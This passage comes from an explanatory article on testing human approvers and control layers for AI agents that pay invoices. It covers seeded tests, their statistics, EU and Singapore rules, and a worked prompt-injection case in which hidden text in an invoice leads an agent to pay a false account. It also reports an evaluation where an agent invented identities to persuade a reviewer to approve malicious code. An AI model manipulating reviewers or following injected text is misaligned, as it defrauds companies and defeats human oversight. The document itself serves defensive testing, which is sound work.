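Decision time is the easiest measure to collect because it needs no fake requests. An approver who allows a payment to a supplier's changed account after four seconds can't have phoned the supplier. The share of very quick decisions is often more informative than the median decision time.

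The host program should choose each test's position at random. If a manager always sends tests first thing in the morning, the company won't detect any decline later in the day. An invoice approver who sees only a few prompts a day has no long session to divide up, so the company can count the prompts since the last seeded test instead.

### How many seeded tests are enough

Suppose approvers catch 16 of 20 seeded tests. The measured catch rate is 80%, but another 20 tests could easily give a different result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method works for small samples. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

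(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If approvers catch 16 of 20 bad test requests, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for their catch rate is about 58% to 92%. The company therefore can't tell whether they miss one bad request in 12 or two in five. Even if they caught all 20, the interval would start at 84%.

The same formula gives an interval of about 12% to 16% for the 143 refusals among Anthropic's 1,053 testers. It is narrower because the sample is much larger.

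Comparing two dialogues takes more tests than measuring one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist, each dialogue needs roughly this many tests:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Catch rate with the old dialogue | Catch rate with the new dialogue | Tests needed for each dialogue |
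|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 70% | 80% | 291 |

The formula also works for a decline during a session. Confirming a fall from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's data, would take about 103 tests at each position.

A single approver tested once a week would need three years to complete the 158 tests for the middle row. A small company can look only for large differences, or bring several people together to judge requests in the copy of the system.

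The formula assumes that every test is independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. If each person judges *m* tests and the correlation between their answers is *r*, the required number of tests grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten tests per person and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 79 to about 221. Adding people is therefore better than giving the same people more tests.

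In the study by Hossain and colleagues, approval rates for bad requests differed by about eight percentage points between the two fullest dialogues, with 120 judgements of bad requests for each. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 455 independent judgements per dialogue, so the inconclusive comparison isn't surprising.

### Running seeded tests safely

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener reports the threat, then shows them either that the picture was fake or what they missed. The test puts nobody in danger because the weapon was never in the bag.

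An approval gate can copy the immediate feedback and the mixing of fake threats with real work. It shouldn't copy the way the X-ray machine alters its display. The gate depends on a dialogue that always shows the actual call, and a feature that could show something else would be useful to an attacker. The host program should instead create a complete fake call and send it through the normal renderer:

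1. Copy an ordinary request and change one parameter. For a false bank account, use one that the company owns but the approvers don't know.
2. Hold back the genuine request until the test is over.
3. Record the fake call on a test list that neither the agent nor the approver can see. The payment service must refuse every call on this list, whatever the approver answers.
4. Show the dialogue at a random time.
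5. Reveal the test as soon as the approver answers. If they choose to check with the supplier, reveal it before they phone and count this as a catch.
6. Show the genuine request, and leave the test out of the spending totals and alarms.

If the third step failed, the money would move only between the company's own accounts. A deletion test needs a similar second safeguard, such as targeting a folder of worthless files.

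Some tests should include pressure from outside the approval dialogue. SC Media reports that in a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve malicious code. A seeded test could imitate this with a message from a supposed colleague who vouches for Northfield's new account. The company should score these tests separately because they measure resistance to persuasion as well as attention.

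### Fairness, and how tests change behaviour

Approvers should know that the company runs seeded tests, but not when. Each test must be fair, meaning that the approver can detect the problem from the dialogue or from a check that the dialogue recommends. Two colleagues can try each test first, and the company should drop any test whose error they can't find.

The results should lead to changes in the dialogue, the rules or the number of prompts. If most approvers miss the same field, the dialogue is probably at fault. Punishing individuals would encourage them to refuse anything unusual, which raises the catch rate but also turns away honest suppliers. Each approver takes only a few tests, so the differences between individuals would mostly be due to chance.

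Frequent tests can also make approvers seem better at catching bad requests than they normally are. In laboratory studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. An approver who sees 20 prompts a week, one of them a test, learns to expect about 5% of requests to be bad. Without tests, the share might be one in a thousand. The extra alertness is useful while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate applies only to approvers who expect a test every week.

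The company can check for this effect by randomly assigning some approvers to weekly tests and others to monthly ones. It can also look at each person's first test, which earlier tests can't have influenced. With few approvers, both methods will give only rough results.

More dangerously, approvers may mistake a real attack for another test and fail to report it. Revealing tests immediately helps prevent this. If an approver refuses a suspicious request and the host program does not identify it as a test, the approver should treat it as a real incident.

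### Replaying old calls through the limits and alarms

The third stage needs no approvers. The company replays a log of past calls, with their original times, through the current limits and monitor. It counts the genuine calls that the limits would have delayed and the false alarms that the monitor would have raised. The log should come from months that the company didn't use to choose its settings, because settings usually look good on the data used to choose them.

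A month without false alarms doesn't establish that they are rare. If they occurred on one working day in seven, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 working days.

The company then adds attacks to a copy of the log. These could include thirty payments of £490, a payment that repeats after every error, or two extra payments a day for a month. For each attack, it records how much money the agent would have sent before the host program stopped it. It should start each attack at many different times, since the token bucket is full at 09:00 but may be empty just after a busy morning.

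A replay can't show how an agent would react to a refusal, because the calls in the log are fixed. A live agent might try another tool or a smaller amount. The company should also plant hidden text in the copy of the system, let the agent run, and measure the time from the first bad call to the pause. It should run part of this drill outside office hours to find out whether the person named in the alert answers or the deputy has to step in.

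### The Northfield payment from start to finish

For a complete check, the tester follows the false payment through every layer. In the copy of the system, they give the agent the Northfield invoice with the hidden text, and the agent proposes to pay £4,860 to the account ending 9032.

The sorting rules come first. The company's records list a different account from the one in the call, so the host program holds the call for a person to review. The dialogue shows the requested account, ending 9032, above the one on file, ending 4417. If the approver refuses, no money leaves the bank.

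If the approver allows the payment, the company loses £4,860 because no other control stops it. The payment about to run is exactly the one they approved, so the hashes match and binding does not block it. The amount is below the £5,000 maximum for one payment, and the day's total stays within the £15,000 cap. The monitor detects a new destination, but it responds to a single such call by sending it to the approval gate, which has already let it through.

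The tester should next try each layer with the others switched off, because a working layer can hide a fault in the one behind it. To test the cap and the alarm, the tester sends a series of £4,860 payments to the false account, each for a different invoice.

| Layer | Effect on the single false payment | What it stops in its own test | Loss before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Stops it if the approver compares the accounts | Any payment the approver refuses | None |
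| Binding | Lets it through | A switch to the account ending 9032 after someone approved 4417 | None |
| Spending cap | Lets it through | The fourth payment | £14,580 |
| Alarm | Lets it through | The second payment | £4,860 |

The outcome of the single payment therefore depends on the approver's catch rate. At 80%, the average loss per attempt is £972. The interval from 20 seeded tests runs from about £400 to £2,000, so the company knows only roughly how well it is protected. If the company refuses every payment to an account that isn't on file, this attack fails whatever the approver does.

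The tester should also try the attack with a changed supplier record. If someone has already replaced Northfield's account on file with the one ending 9032, the sorting rules treat the payment as routine and pass it to the automated reviewer, so a person might never see the dialogue's "changed today" warning. The company can prevent this by treating any recently changed account as not on file until a second person has confirmed it with the supplier.

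The last step is to check the records. Tsipursky recommends simulating an agent that presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes an important term, to test whether employees notice and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened. For Northfield, someone who took no part in the test should be able to tell from the log where the false account came from, what the approver saw, and which payment went through.

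### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight covers only high-risk systems. The National Law Review's examples include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that rejects loan applications would fall into these categories, but one that pays supplier invoices probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in or specify measures to be implemented by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

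As appropriate to the case, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For an invoice agent, a safe state would mean that no queued payment runs later.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. A practical difficulty is that the provider may design the dialogue while the deployer decides how many prompts each person gets, and both affect how carefully people check. A warning about automation bias is also weak protection, because many participants in the HAT-Lab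 study missed attacks despite an alert.

The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. But it requires effective oversight, and a measured catch rate is much better evidence of that than a training certificate. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

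These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

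### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework with banks and technology companies called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that might initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. SAFR is closer to an approval gate than Article 14 is, but it isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

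SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components:

- **Agent identity** ties each proposed action to a registered agent and verifies it before any other check.
- **The controls repository** holds the institution's rules, drawn from sources such as its policies, regulations and the user's mandate.
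- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses to deny it, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it.
- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

A structured record links the components and contains the agent's intended action, the reason for it, and the evidence supporting the decision. If the agent supplies the reason, the dialogue should label it as the agent's claim.

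According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that companies have already applied SAFR to payments, with agents executing routine transactions within set mandates. These cases show that companies can use the framework, but not how well people judge the requests escalated to them.
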